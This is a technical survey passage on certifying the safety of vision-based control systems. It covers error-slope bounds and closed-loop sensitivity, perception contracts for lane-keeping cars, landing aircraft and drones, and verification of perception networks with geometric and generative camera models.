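The error bounds used so far hold throughout the safe set, but a trained network may not have such a bound. It tends to be accurate on images like its training images, and its errors can grow on others. Suppose a network learned to estimate a car's position from pictures taken near the middle of the lane. A slightly wrong estimate makes the car drift away from the middle, where the next picture is less like the training images, so the next error is larger and the car drifts further.

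This makes the safety argument circular. The estimates are accurate only if the car stays near the training data, and the car stays there only if the estimates are accurate. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, break the circle for plants with linear equations of motion. (The MR-CBF paper came a year later from a partly overlapping group.)

### Error growth and closed-loop sensitivity

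Time now runs in steps, and the plant obeys

x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Hw_k

where A, B and H are known matrices and w_k is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The network may estimate only part of the state, such as the position, and e(x) is its error at state x. Let R0 be the largest error at any training point x_d. The slope bound S limits how fast the error can change with distance from such a point, up to a distance r. Together they give

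‖e(x)‖ ≤ R0 + S‖x − x_d‖ whenever ‖x − x_d‖ ≤ r

With R0 = 0.05 and S = 0.2, the error half a metre from a training point is at most 0.15 m.

A slope bound is weaker than a Lipschitz constant because it compares each state only with a training point, not with every neighbour. The error may jump between two nearby states as long as it stays below the limit at both. A sudden failure right next to a training point would break the bound. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* gives an example in which a single failure is enough to make an unstable plant leave a region for good. The perception map is perfect throughout the region except at one point, and a suitable sequence of waypoints leads the plant to that point.

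Perception errors in turn affect the plant. With a linear controller, each past error adds its own contribution to the present state. The closed-loop sensitivity ‖Φ_xe‖ is the largest deviation that errors of size at most 1 can cause, however they vary over time.

For example, let x be a machine's distance from its planned route, and suppose this distance grows by half at each step unless the controller corrects it:

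x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + u_k + w_k

If the controller subtracts the estimated distance, so that u_k = −x̂_k, the loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k − e_k + w_k. An error shifts the next state by its full size, the one after by half that, the next by a quarter, and so on. The sensitivity is therefore 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Disturbances of up to 0.15 per step add up the same way, to at most 0.3. If all the training images come from the route itself, this 0.3 is the planned deviation d, the furthest the machine can get from the training data when its estimates are perfect.

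### The condition that closes the loop

Let E be the largest error during a run and D the largest distance from the training data. Each limits the other:

E ≤ R0 + S·D
D ≤ d + ‖Φ_xe‖·E

An error of size 1 can move the plant by ‖Φ_xe‖, which can add S‖Φ_xe‖ of new error. If this product is below 1, the effect dies out, and substituting each inequality into the other gives

D ≤ (d + ‖Φ_xe‖R0) / (1 − S‖Φ_xe‖)
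E ≤ (R0 + S·d) / (1 − S‖Φ_xe‖)

The slope bound holds only up to the distance r, so the limit on D must not exceed r. Dean and colleagues state this as a limit on ‖Φ_xe‖. Rearranged, it becomes an error budget:

R0 + S·r ≤ (r − d) / ‖Φ_xe‖

The left-hand side is the largest error the network can make within a distance r of its training data. The right-hand side is the largest error under which the controller keeps the plant within that distance. The right-hand side is therefore a tolerable error as defined earlier, with the neighbourhood of the training data in place of the safe set.

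With r = 1, the machine's error budget is (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35. The network's error within that radius is at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the condition holds. The machine then stays within 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 of the route, and the network's error never exceeds 0.11/0.6 = 0.183.

The argument is not circular, because each state depends only on earlier errors, so the bound can be checked one step at a time. Before any error has acted, the machine is within 0.3 of the route. If no error so far has exceeded 0.183, the machine is at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.183 = 0.667 from the route. This is less than r, so the slope bound applies and the present error is at most 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.183. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

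These limits are exact for this machine. If the network reads low by 20% plus a further 0.05, and the wind pushes with a steady 0.15, the loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.7x_k + 0.2. The distance approaches 0.667 and the size of the error approaches 0.183.

The published error bound has d + R0 in the numerator, but the proof gives R0 + S·d. *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (Dean, 2021) repeats the published formula. For the machine, it gives 0.583 instead of 0.183, which is pessimistic but harmless. When S is above 1 and d is nonzero, the printed bound is too small, and an engineer who relied on it would underestimate the error. The condition on ‖Φ_xe‖ is correct in both texts.

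The budget depends strongly on the controller. If the machine's controller multiplies the estimate by a gain K, so that u_k = −Kx̂_k, the numbers are:

| Gain K | Sensitivity ‖Φ_xe‖ | Planned deviation d | Error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.175 |

At K = 2, the network's 0.25 exceeds the tolerable limit. If the network reads 20% too high and gusts keep changing direction, the machine can end up more than 1 unit from its route within 11 steps.

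The guarantee that the state stays within distance D of the training data implies safety only if every state within that distance is in the safe set. For the machine, the route therefore has to stay at least 0.667 from anything dangerous.

### When the condition cannot be relaxed

Dean and colleagues show that this condition cannot be loosened for some plants, although arguments that multiply worst cases together are often too cautious. They consider bringing a plant to rest at the origin, with no disturbances and a perfect estimate at the origin. Then d and R0 are both zero, and the condition reduces to S‖Φ_xe‖ < 1. They prove that if a constant error does as much damage as any varying error could, some error function with slope S = 1/‖Φ_xe‖ stops the plant from settling at the origin.

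The machine with K = 1 belongs to this class. Its sensitivity is 2, so the critical slope is 0.5. A network with that slope may output only half the true distance. The loop is then x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k − 0.5x_k = x_k, and the machine stays where it is. The inequality must therefore be strict here, whereas the published condition also allows equality.

The paper's example is a double integrator with an LQG controller, a standard design that applies feedback to a Kalman filter's estimate of the state. The filter forms this estimate by weighing each measurement against a prediction from the plant's equations. The perception error lowers the estimates of both position and speed by the true position divided by ‖Φ_xe‖. A mass at rest on the positive side of the origin therefore appears to be moving back towards the origin, so the controller applies no force and the mass stays where it is.

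The result covers only the slope term and assumes the most harmful error function with that slope. A network whose estimates are 50% too high also has an error slope of 0.5, but with it the machine returns to its route in a single step. An engineer who knows the direction of the errors may therefore be able to accept a steeper slope.

### Designing a controller for the budget

The sensitivity and the planned deviation both depend on the controller, so a designer can choose a controller that meets the condition. Searching over controller gains is awkward because the sensitivity is not a convex function of the gains. Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis, which optimises the closed-loop responses instead. Linear equations describe which responses a linear controller can produce, and the condition is a convex constraint on those responses. A formula then gives the controller that produces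 the chosen responses. To keep the problem finite, they require every response to die out within 200 steps.

They apply this to a vehicle that has to follow waypoints. If successive waypoints are at most Δ apart and lie within r_ref of the training data, the condition becomes

(R0 + S·r)‖Φ_xe‖ + Δ‖Φ_track‖ + r_ref ≤ r

where ‖Φ_track‖ is the largest tracking error that waypoint changes of size at most 1 can cause. The designer cannot make both responses arbitrarily small. In the thesis, Dean points out that a better perception map and more comprehensive training data leave room for more ambitious tasks, with larger jumps between waypoints or routes further from the data. The thesis treats S as an assumption about the setting, because estimating it from samples requires further assumptions that are no more natural.

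The design is simpler with the kind of uniform error bound ε that *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* derives for a regression method with dense training data. It holds wherever the measured part of the state is within r of the origin. Let r_max be the distance of the furthest waypoint, T the largest tracking deviation with perfect estimates, and ‖CΦ_xe‖ the sensitivity of the measured part. The constraint on the controller is

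r_max + T + ε‖CΦ_xe‖ ≤ r

Solving it for ε gives the admissible uniform error:

ε ≤ (r − r_max − T) / ‖CΦ_xe‖

For the machine with K = 1 and its route at the origin, this is again 0.35. If the waypoints lie up to 0.4 from the origin and T is still 0.3, it falls to 0.15.

This formula applies to a given controller. To find how much error a redesigned controller could tolerate, the engineer can fix ε, check whether any set of responses satisfies the constraint, and repeat with larger values until none does. Each check is a convex problem. A nonlinear controller may tolerate more than the largest ε that passes, and so may a linear one, because the constraint assumes that the worst waypoints and errors always coincide.

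### Tests with camera images

Dean and colleagues tested the method with two kinds of images. The simple ones showed a blurry white circle on a black background, at 64 × 64 pixels. The realistic ones were dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA, at 800 × 600 pixels. In both cases the simulated vehicle had to follow a closed path. It moved as a double integrator in each of two directions, so the tests did not model the steering behaviour of a real car.

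A linear map estimated the circle's position. Two methods were tried on the driving images, a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual odometry method that matches features in the current image with those in about 200 reference images. For all three, plots of the error against the distance to the nearest training point showed the pattern that a slope bound assumes.

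In a comparison over 200 runs, controllers designed with the sensitivity condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while ordinary LQG and L1 controllers drove it away from the data and perception then failed. An L1 controller minimises the worst deviation that errors of a fixed maximum size can cause.

The failure of the L1 controllers is more informative because they already allow for worst-case errors. They do not account for errors growing as the vehicle moves away from the training data. In a poster on the work, Dean and colleagues add that visual odometry failed less often than the network, and they relate this to the different slopes of the two error functions.

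The published tracking errors are medians and quartiles, so they don't show how large the errors were in the worst runs. Visual odometry may also violate the slope bound whenever it fails to match features. The safe runs suggest this did not happen with the robust controllers, but the theorem cannot rule it out.

### Accurate filters in changed conditions

LQG controllers have another weakness when perception gets worse. Their Kalman filter weights camera measurements according to the expected error statistics, which rain or darkness can change. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* that the lowest sensitivity a linear filter can have to such changes falls strictly as the designer accepts a larger error in the expected conditions. They measure error by the mean squared estimation error, and sensitivity by how fast that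 error rises with the variance of the measurement noise. The Kalman filter is at the accurate but sensitive end of this tradeoff.

A single filter step shows why. Suppose the prediction from the plant's equations has an error variance of 1. The camera's error variance is 1 in clear weather and 4 in rain. The filter averages the two, with weight K on the camera, so the resulting variance is (1 − K)² + K² times the camera's variance:

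| Weight on the camera | Clear weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Kalman filter) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A filter that ignores the camera is completely insensitive to rain, but it is also the least accurate in clear weather.

Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated vehicle that followed a path. The controller with the Kalman filter tracked better at the expected noise variance of 0.1, but one with a filter that relied less on the measurements tracked better when the variance rose to 2.5. Because their proof assumes Gaussian noise, they also tested six filters on the errors of a perception map from CARLA, in clear and rainy weather, and the most accurate filter was again the most sensitive.

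The paper's title overstates the theorem. The theorem keeps the perception map fixed and varies only the filter, so it gives no reason to prefer a less accurate network. In the error budget, lowering R0 or S always helps. The theorem also concerns average errors, whereas ‖Φ_xe‖ concerns the worst case. Still, a designer faces a similar tradeoff in both settings. A controller that relies less on the camera usually passes on less of the camera's error, but it also corrects real disturbances more slowly, which increases d.

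### Nonlinear plants

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends image-based system level synthesis to nonlinear plants. The method passes each image through DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and a smaller trained network reduces the output to a few numbers. A linear function of the state predicts these numbers, with an error bound that depends on the state.

The method optimises a trajectory and a feedback controller together. It uses a linear approximation of the plant's equations around the trajectory, and this approximation gets worse as the plant deviates from the trajectory. This creates another circular dependency, because the errors and the deviation affect each other. Leeman and colleagues resolve it by having the optimisation choose an allowed deviation τ_k for each step, along with the trajectory and controller. They bound the approximation and perception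 errors for all deviations up to τ_k, and require that these errors cannot push the plant further than τ_k from the trajectory.

Because the error bound depends on the state, the planner can also avoid places where the network's perception error is large. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, the researchers hid the middle of the scene behind an almost opaque patch. The planned route went around the patch, while the route from a planner that assumed perfect measurements went through it.

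The VISION-SLS paper also compares its method with an earlier one based on conformal prediction, a statistical way to bound errors. The task was to drive a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car using 64 laser distance readings instead of images. VISION-SLS was safe in 100% of runs, against 93% for the earlier method, but the 93% comes from the earlier method's own paper, so the two were not tested side by side.

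The guarantee requires the perception error to stay within the calibrated bound, but the calibration does not ensure this. It fits a polynomial above the errors measured at sample states, but allows some errors to exceed the polynomial at a penalty. In the car park, the bound covered 91.4% of 500 test states after calibration with 50 samples, and 99% after calibration with 500 or more. At 99% coverage, about a quarter of 30-step runs would contain at least one error outside the bound if such errors occurred independently.

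Most such errors seem to do no harm. The method violated a constraint in 12 of 750 car park runs (1.6%), compared with 6.5% for the planner that assumed perfect measurements. If every assumption of the proof had held, the method would have had no violations. In a simulated quadrotor task with an onboard camera, neither the method nor the planner that assumed perfect measurements violated a constraint. On a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that steered through an office using its own camera, all three runs were safe.

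## Error limits that vary with the state: perception contracts

The error bound in VISION-SLS depends on where the network is reliable, and the limit ε̄(x) of Dean and colleagues depends on where the controller has slack. Both limit only the size of an error. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Because these sets can have any shape and need not be centred on x, a contract can also restrict the direction of an error.

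### Correctness and conformance

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract by two conditions, which apply to a chosen region of states and a chosen range of environments, such as the light and weather in which the system will operate.

- **Correctness:** the loop is safe if the controller always receives an estimate from M(x), whichever one that is.
- **Conformance:** at every state in the region and in every environment in the range, the real perception system's estimate lies in M(x).

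Correctness is the controller premise, with a set of allowed estimates M(x) for each state x instead of a single error bound. Conformance is the perception premise. The uniform bound for the repaired cart is the special case in which M(x) is the set of all estimates within 0.4 m of x.

That cart can have a much more generous contract. Suppose its controller acts ten times a second, its driver keeps asking for 1 m/s, and the filter still enforces u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4. In one step the cart moves at most 10 cm, so at any position up to 1.9 m every estimate is harmless. Closer to the line, the cart stays behind it if

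x̂ ≥ 10x − 18.4

At 1.95 m the estimate may be up to 85 cm too short, and at the line up to 40 cm. The contract always permits overestimates. A camera that loses track of its position a metre before the line would fail the uniform requirement but could still conform to this contract.

Enlarging the sets makes conformance easier and correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, any camera conforms, but the cart may drive over the line. Shrinking M(x) to the true position alone makes the loop safe, but no real camera conforms. A designer therefore needs sets large enough for the network to conform and small enough for the controller to keep the cart safe, and for some networks no such sets exist.

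Conformance has to hold at every state the system reaches, which raises the same worry about circularity as a single bound. Li and colleagues reply that the region can be a very crude overestimate of the reachable states. The engineer then computes which states the loop can reach when the estimates can take any value in M(x). If they all lie in the region, the step-by-step argument used for the slope bound applies here too. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) prove the same result by induction for contracts built on an invariant, a property that each step of the loop must preserve.

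### Keeping a car in its lane

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, applied this idea to a simulated electric car on a straight lane 4 m wide. The car drives at 2.8 m/s and updates its steering every 0.1 s. From each camera image, LaneNet and some geometry estimate the offset d from the lane centre, in metres, and the angle ψ between the lane and the car's heading, in radians. The controller steers by the angle

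ψ + arctan(0.45d / 2.8)

up to a limit of 0.61 radians, or 35°. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre and at most 15° out of line.

The invariant requires that the tracking error V = √(d² + ψ²), computed from the true values, never grow from one step to the next. In the starting region V is at most 1.23, so a car that preserves the invariant stays within 1.23 m of the centre, inside the lane edge at 2 m.

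Hsieh and colleagues divide the starting region into a grid of cells and compute the permitted set for each cell in two steps:

1. A linear regression predicts LaneNet's typical output from the true values. This prediction becomes the centre of the permitted set, so the set follows any systematic bias of the network.
2. An optimisation program searches all states in the cell for the estimate nearest to this centre that would make V grow. The permitted set is a disc with a radius just below that distance.

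Correctness therefore holds by construction. As a further check, a program analysis tool confirmed that the controller's C code preserves the invariant for every estimate in the discs. The computation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

The discs leave out some errors that the controller can tolerate. Suppose the car is 1 m from the centre and parallel to the lane. V then grows only if the car steers away from the centre. If the heading estimate is correct, the offset estimate can be up to 1 m too small, or too large by any amount. If the offset estimate is correct, the heading estimate can be up to 9° wrong in the harmful direction. But a disc centred on the true values can have a radius of only 0.16, because the radius gives an error of one metre the same weight as an error of one radian. The disc therefore excludes an offset error of 20 cm, which would do no harm on its own.

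At 10 cm from the centre, the same calculation gives a radius of 0.016, which allows 1.6 cm of offset error or 0.9° of heading error. The network would have to be most accurate where the car is safest, because a car close to the ideal position and heading can hardly move without increasing V.

Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often LaneNet's output fell inside the discs, using at least 300 images per cell. On the finest grid, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. It was close to zero near the lane centre, and low where the car was far from the centre and heading further away. Smaller cells raised the share, because the regression fits a small cell better and a single bad state limits fewer others. Testing on only one type of road also raised it.

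The failures near the centre come from the invariant. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that V stay below 1.27, these failures disappeared, but those of cars heading out of the lane remained. An earlier version of the analysis, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), used an error function that is zero whenever offset and heading cancel in the steering formula, and the low-scoring cells formed a band across the whole grid. A low share in a cell can therefore result from the chosen invariant, and an engineer should rule this out before retraining the network.

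### Sets that fit the network's errors

Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant for the same car so that V may grow as long as it stays below 1. Every training estimate then preserved the invariant in 30 of the 40 cells, up from 22. In the other ten, LaneNet had produced estimates that break even the relaxed invariant. No contract based on this invariant can satisfy both conditions in those cells, because M(x) would have to include an estimate that correctness excludes. Solving this requires a better network, a different controller or a smaller operating region.

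They also replaced the discs with decision trees, which can describe irregular sets using a series of inequalities. A learning algorithm learns a tree that separates harmless from harmful estimates. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm adds this counterexample to its data and learns a new tree.

With the relaxed invariant, the discs contained 94.7% of the harmless training estimates in an average safe cell and 64.2% in the worst one. In cells that also had harmful estimates, the discs contained only 50.9% of the harmless ones on average. The trees contained nearly all the harmless estimates in both kinds of cell. However, the search for a tree took about 95 seconds per cell instead of 5, and it failed in two of the 40 cells, and in seven when the trees used a larger set of inequalities.

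An engineer can also use such a contract to check a network during test drives where other sensors record the car's true position. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car misjudged which lane it was in. The resulting steering preserved the invariant at low speed but would not have at higher speed. A contract computed for the whole speed range exposes this error even if the test car is driving slowly.

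### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

Hsieh and colleagues derive the size of each set from safety and then measure conformance. Li and colleagues instead fit the sets to the network's errors and then check whether the loop is safe. Their sets are balls whose centre and radius vary with the state, and they find the centre by ordinary regression on sampled estimates.

Quantile regression fits the radius as a curve that lies above a chosen share of the data points. It penalizes points above the curve more than points the same distance below, about ten times as much for a share of 91%. The fitted radius then covers about 91% of the sampled errors, and it can be small where the network is accurate and large elsewhere.

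An algorithm named DaRePC then computes every state the loop could reach with estimates from these balls. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the reachable states always meet the safety requirement, the algorithm returns the contract and the range of environments it covers.
- If they lie entirely outside the requirement at some time, it returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
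- If they lie partly outside, it splits the starting states, removes environments in which the estimates are poor, fits a new contract and repeats the check.

Li and colleagues prove that this search ends if the balls shrink onto the network's actual estimates as the range of environments narrows, and if the system is either safe or unsafe by some margin.

The landing aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 m, and must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The environment parameters are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

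For one set of starting positions, DaRePC found a safe range of environments after 12 rounds. It removed most of the darkest and brightest conditions, as well as some ordinary daylight conditions in which sun glare hid the runway markings. Some dim conditions remained because the sun at the same angle lit the runway well enough. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it violated the requirement.

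In the other case study, a drone with 12 state variables had to fly through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of a laboratory, under varying fog and light. DaRePC needed 23 rounds and accepted only conditions close to clear and bright.

| | Landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance demanded | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance measured on sampled states | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance measured along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
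| Safe runs in accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The safety proof requires every estimate to lie in its ball, and both systems fall far short of this. In the 30 landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates lay outside, about 14 per landing, and the proof covers a landing only if none do. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the computed reachable states, so most of the estimates outside their balls must have been harmless. But this evidence comes from the simulations, and if each landing had a 5% chance of failing, all 30 would still succeed about a fifth of the time.

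The drone's position estimate comes from a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones, so the same state can produce different estimates depending on the flight so far. A contract that depends only on the current state cannot capture this. Li and colleagues sampled along the planned route, where the history is similar to that of a real run, so the measured conformance may not hold on a different route.

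In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the approach from safety to stability. Their contracts permit only estimates that preserve a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that decreases as the system settles. They use these contracts to find the environments in which a vision-based system remains stable.

### Deriving the requirement without the network

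The generous contract for the cart came from its equations and filter alone. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this approach for an aircraft that taxis using a vision network, TaxiNet. According to Li and colleagues, the method generates the weakest assumption about the network, meaning the least demanding requirement under which the whole system is still correct. It derives this assumption from the safety requirement and the known components, without using the network's behavior. It also models the system with discrete states and probabilities of moving between them, whereas the contracts described so far use continuous states.

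Such an assumption remains valid when a new network replaces the old one, whereas the discs for the lane-keeping car have to be recomputed after retraining because their centres follow LaneNet's bias. A failed test is also more informative, because an estimate outside the largest correct set can break the invariant at the next step. An estimate outside a disc may be harmless, like the 20 cm offset error.

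Astorga and colleagues object that this largest set may be too complicated to write down in any simple logic. For the cart it is a single inequality, but for the lane-keeping car its boundary depends on trigonometric functions of both the state and the estimate. They therefore look for a simpler set that still contains the errors the network makes. The simpler set excludes some harmless estimates that the network has never produced but a new network might.

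### Inverse contracts at run time

A controller cannot look up M(x) while it runs, because it doesn't know x. It can, however, ask which true states are compatible with the estimate it has received. This is the inverse contract:

M⁻¹(x̂) = all states x for which x̂ lies in M(x)

If the perception system conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. For the uniform bound of 0.4 m, the inverse contains all positions within 0.4 m of the estimate, the candidate states that a measurement-robust filter accounts for.

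A contract that allows large errors is of little use for inferring the true state from an estimate. Under the cart's largest correct contract, an estimate of 1.6 m is compatible with every position up to the line, so it gives the controller no useful information. A contract used at run time should have sets as small as the network's real errors allow.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned an inverse contract from data and used it to land a real quadcopter. The quadcopter had to stop its motors within a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high around the landing pad's position. A motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's own position. Standard software located the pad from camera images of a printed marker on it, so the perception system contained no neural network. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture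 system were not synchronised.

Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements. It took the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position and returned an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training used one penalty for ellipsoids that missed the true position and another for large ellipsoids. The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside the permitted box. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again.

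The quadcopter landed safely in all ten runs, but in only one of ten when it instead treated its first estimate as accurate. Checking whether an estimate was too uncertain to act on therefore helped, although a simple rule to measure again from close up might have achieved some of the same improvement. A new measurement also might not be more accurate, so the quadcopter could keep measuring and never land.

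The learned sets depended strongly on the camera's delay. Sun and colleagues report that the ellipsoid failed to contain the true position in 0.19% of measurements with the camera buffer used in training, and in 11.05% with a buffer five times as large. (The 0.19% figure seems inconsistent with their reported total of about 300 test measurements, in which a single miss would be 0.33%.) Changing one software setting could thus invalidate the contract even if the perception algorithm stayed the same.

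### Correcting the estimates of a cruise control

The cruise-control correction by Miao and colleagues uses an inverse contract to find the possible true states, then acts on the riskiest one. To learn the contract, they trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, to predict the true state from the estimate. The prediction varies slightly each time new weights are drawn, and these predictions together form the set of possible states.

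The 54 scenarios combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe when the controllers used the true state, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when they used the networks' estimates. The correction kept the original nine safe, made 33 of the other 45 safe, and increased the travel time by only 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to failed conformance, but this is probably only part of the explanation. On separate test data, 8.8% of the true states lay outside the learned sets, so many of the recovered runs presumably also included true states outside these sets.

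The results also depend on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the road. Three occurred with the Stanley controller and none with a simpler geometric one, although all three ran on the same roads in the same weather. A controller may tolerate some misses better than others do, or it may keep the car closer to the states in the training data.

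Another possible cause is the choice of the riskiest state. The safety theorem assumes that an input safe for the riskier of two states is also safe for the other. This is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a long one. It fails for the position in the lane, because steering that keeps a car near the left edge in the lane would drive a car near the right edge out of it, whichever of the two counts as riskier. When the set of possible states includes both, the correction can choose the wrong side even if the perception system conforms perfectly.

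## Proving that a network meets the bound

The safety proof for a perception contract requires conformance, and the studies described so far only measured it on samples. A proof has to cover every image that the camera can deliver. For a single error bound ε, the claim is

for every state x in the safe set and every permitted environment w,
‖q̂(p(x, w)) − x‖ ≤ ε

Here p(x, w) is the image the camera takes at x in the light, weather and surroundings described by w. A limit that varies with the state can replace ε. If the network estimates only position, x stands for position alone.

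Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, were the first to prove a claim of this kind. Such a proof needs the network, the set of states, and the process that turns a state into an image. The set of states is easy to write down, but the process usually isn't.

### What a verifier takes as input

A neural network verifier is a program that bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs. The set must have a simple shape, most often a box that gives each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness. Many verifiers carry these ranges through the network layer by layer. If one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, a neuron that subtracts the second from the first outputs a value between 0.2 and 0.5, and the next layer starts from that range. The computed ranges contain every possible output but can be too wide, so a verifier may fail to prove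 a true claim. Slower methods split the box or solve an optimisation problem to get closer to the exact range.

The set of images that a camera can produce cannot be described by giving each pixel its own range. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies the taxiing aircraft, whose network receives images of 8 × 16 pixels. The aircraft's state has two variables with obvious ranges, but to define the possible images, an engineer would have to specify which combinations of 128 brightness values look like a runway.

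If a camera sees a single row of seven pixels and a bright line always covers exactly one of them, it can produce seven images. The smallest box containing these images lets every pixel range from black to white, so it includes all 128 black-and-white patterns, even the blank row and the fully white row. A test on this box also has no single correct answer, because the box mixes all seven positions of the line. The engineer can divide the states into small cells and test the network on one box per cell. But this requires knowing how bright each pixel can get as the state varies within a cell, and that requires a model of the camera and everything in front of it.

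Verification researchers have mostly avoided this problem by computing pixel radii, which cover only a small box around each sample image. Even if the network is accurate at every sample and its estimate barely changes within a radius of 0.02 (where black is 0 and white is 1), it can be arbitrarily wrong on images outside these boxes.

Such images are easy to find. In Yang and Rinard's road scene, the road has brightness 0.3, the side lines have brightness 1, and the brightness changes from one to the other over about 10 cm. Moving the camera sideways by only 3 mm changes a pixel on this edge by more than 0.02. Katz and colleagues add that pixel noise does not capture changes in lighting or skid marks on the runway.

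### Computing the images from geometry

Yang and Rinard's scene is simple enough to calculate. A camera 1 m above a straight road may be up to 2 m from the centreline and turned by up to 60° either way. (Their length unit is roughly 5 cm, and the figures here use that scale.) A small convolutional network estimates the offset and the angle from an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The proof has four steps:

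1. Divide the states into 960,000 cells, each 5 mm wide and 0.1° high.
2. For each cell and each pixel, find the brightest and darkest points that the pixel can show while the camera moves within the cell. These ranges form the box.
3. Let a verifier compute the lowest and highest estimates over the box.
4. Take the largest difference between these estimates and the true values in the cell.

If a cell covers offsets from 1.000 to 1.005 m and the estimates lie between 0.98 and 1.04 m, the error in that cell is at most 4 cm.

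The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors and proved that the offset error never exceeds 63 cm and the angle error never exceeds 7.13°. For 99% of the states, the offset bound was below 13 cm. Yang and Rinard also searched for large errors by sampling and found an offset error of 46 cm. The network therefore fails a limit of 40 cm and meets a limit of 65 cm. A limit of 50 cm remains undecided until someone repeats the proof with smaller cells.

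The proof takes longer with smaller cells or more state variables. Adding a third variable, divided into 1,000 steps, would increase the computing time from 15 hours to about 20 months on the same computers. The proof covers only the calculated scene, which contains no shadows, other vehicles or dirt on the lens.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera as a neural network, so that an ordinary verifier can handle the camera and the controller together. The aircraft in the paper lands by looking at the two edge lines of a runway. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which networks built from ReLU units can't do exactly, because these units output max(z, 0) and can only produce functions made of flat pieces. The paper therefore describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, so that the division is part of the change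 of coordinates and the network doesn't have to compute it.

The network must still decide which pixels are bright. A pixel is bright if a runway line crosses one of its four sides. The network tests for a crossing by checking whether the ends of each segment lie on opposite sides of the other, which means comparing the signs of a few linear expressions. Two numbers a and b have the same sign if |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and an absolute value can be computed with two ReLUs, since |z| = max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0). The complete test needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line.

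The resulting camera network is exact but large. For images of 16 × 16 pixels and two lines, it has almost 35,000 ReLUs, while the controller has two layers of 128 neurons. At 640 × 480 pixels, it would have about 42 million ReLUs.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry also derive the tolerance before checking the network. They divide the states into 4,096 regions and compute how far the command can differ from the command at a region's centre before the landing violates its safety requirement. A verifier then checks that the combined network stays within this tolerance, which takes an average of 76 seconds per region. They report that the network is safe. The published timings cover 100 random regions and regions 1 to 500.

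The requirement was weak, since the aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe region for 20 steps, or two seconds. The computed tolerance allowed the commanded pitch rate to be wrong by 1.1 radians per second, or about 63° per second. The proof applies to a real landing only if the camera sees two bright lines on a black background, without noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of noise and the growth with the number of pixels as limitations.

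### Learning the images from examples

Most scenes are more complex than two lines, so Katz and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to produce the images. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. During training, another network classifies images as generated or recorded, and the generator is adjusted to make its images harder to distinguish from recorded ones. The training data consisted of 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from the same 200 m of one runway.

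Most verifiers cannot process networks like the first generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 units, to copy it. They connected the simpler generator's output to the input of the perception network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and each has a known range, so the verifier can work with boxes again.

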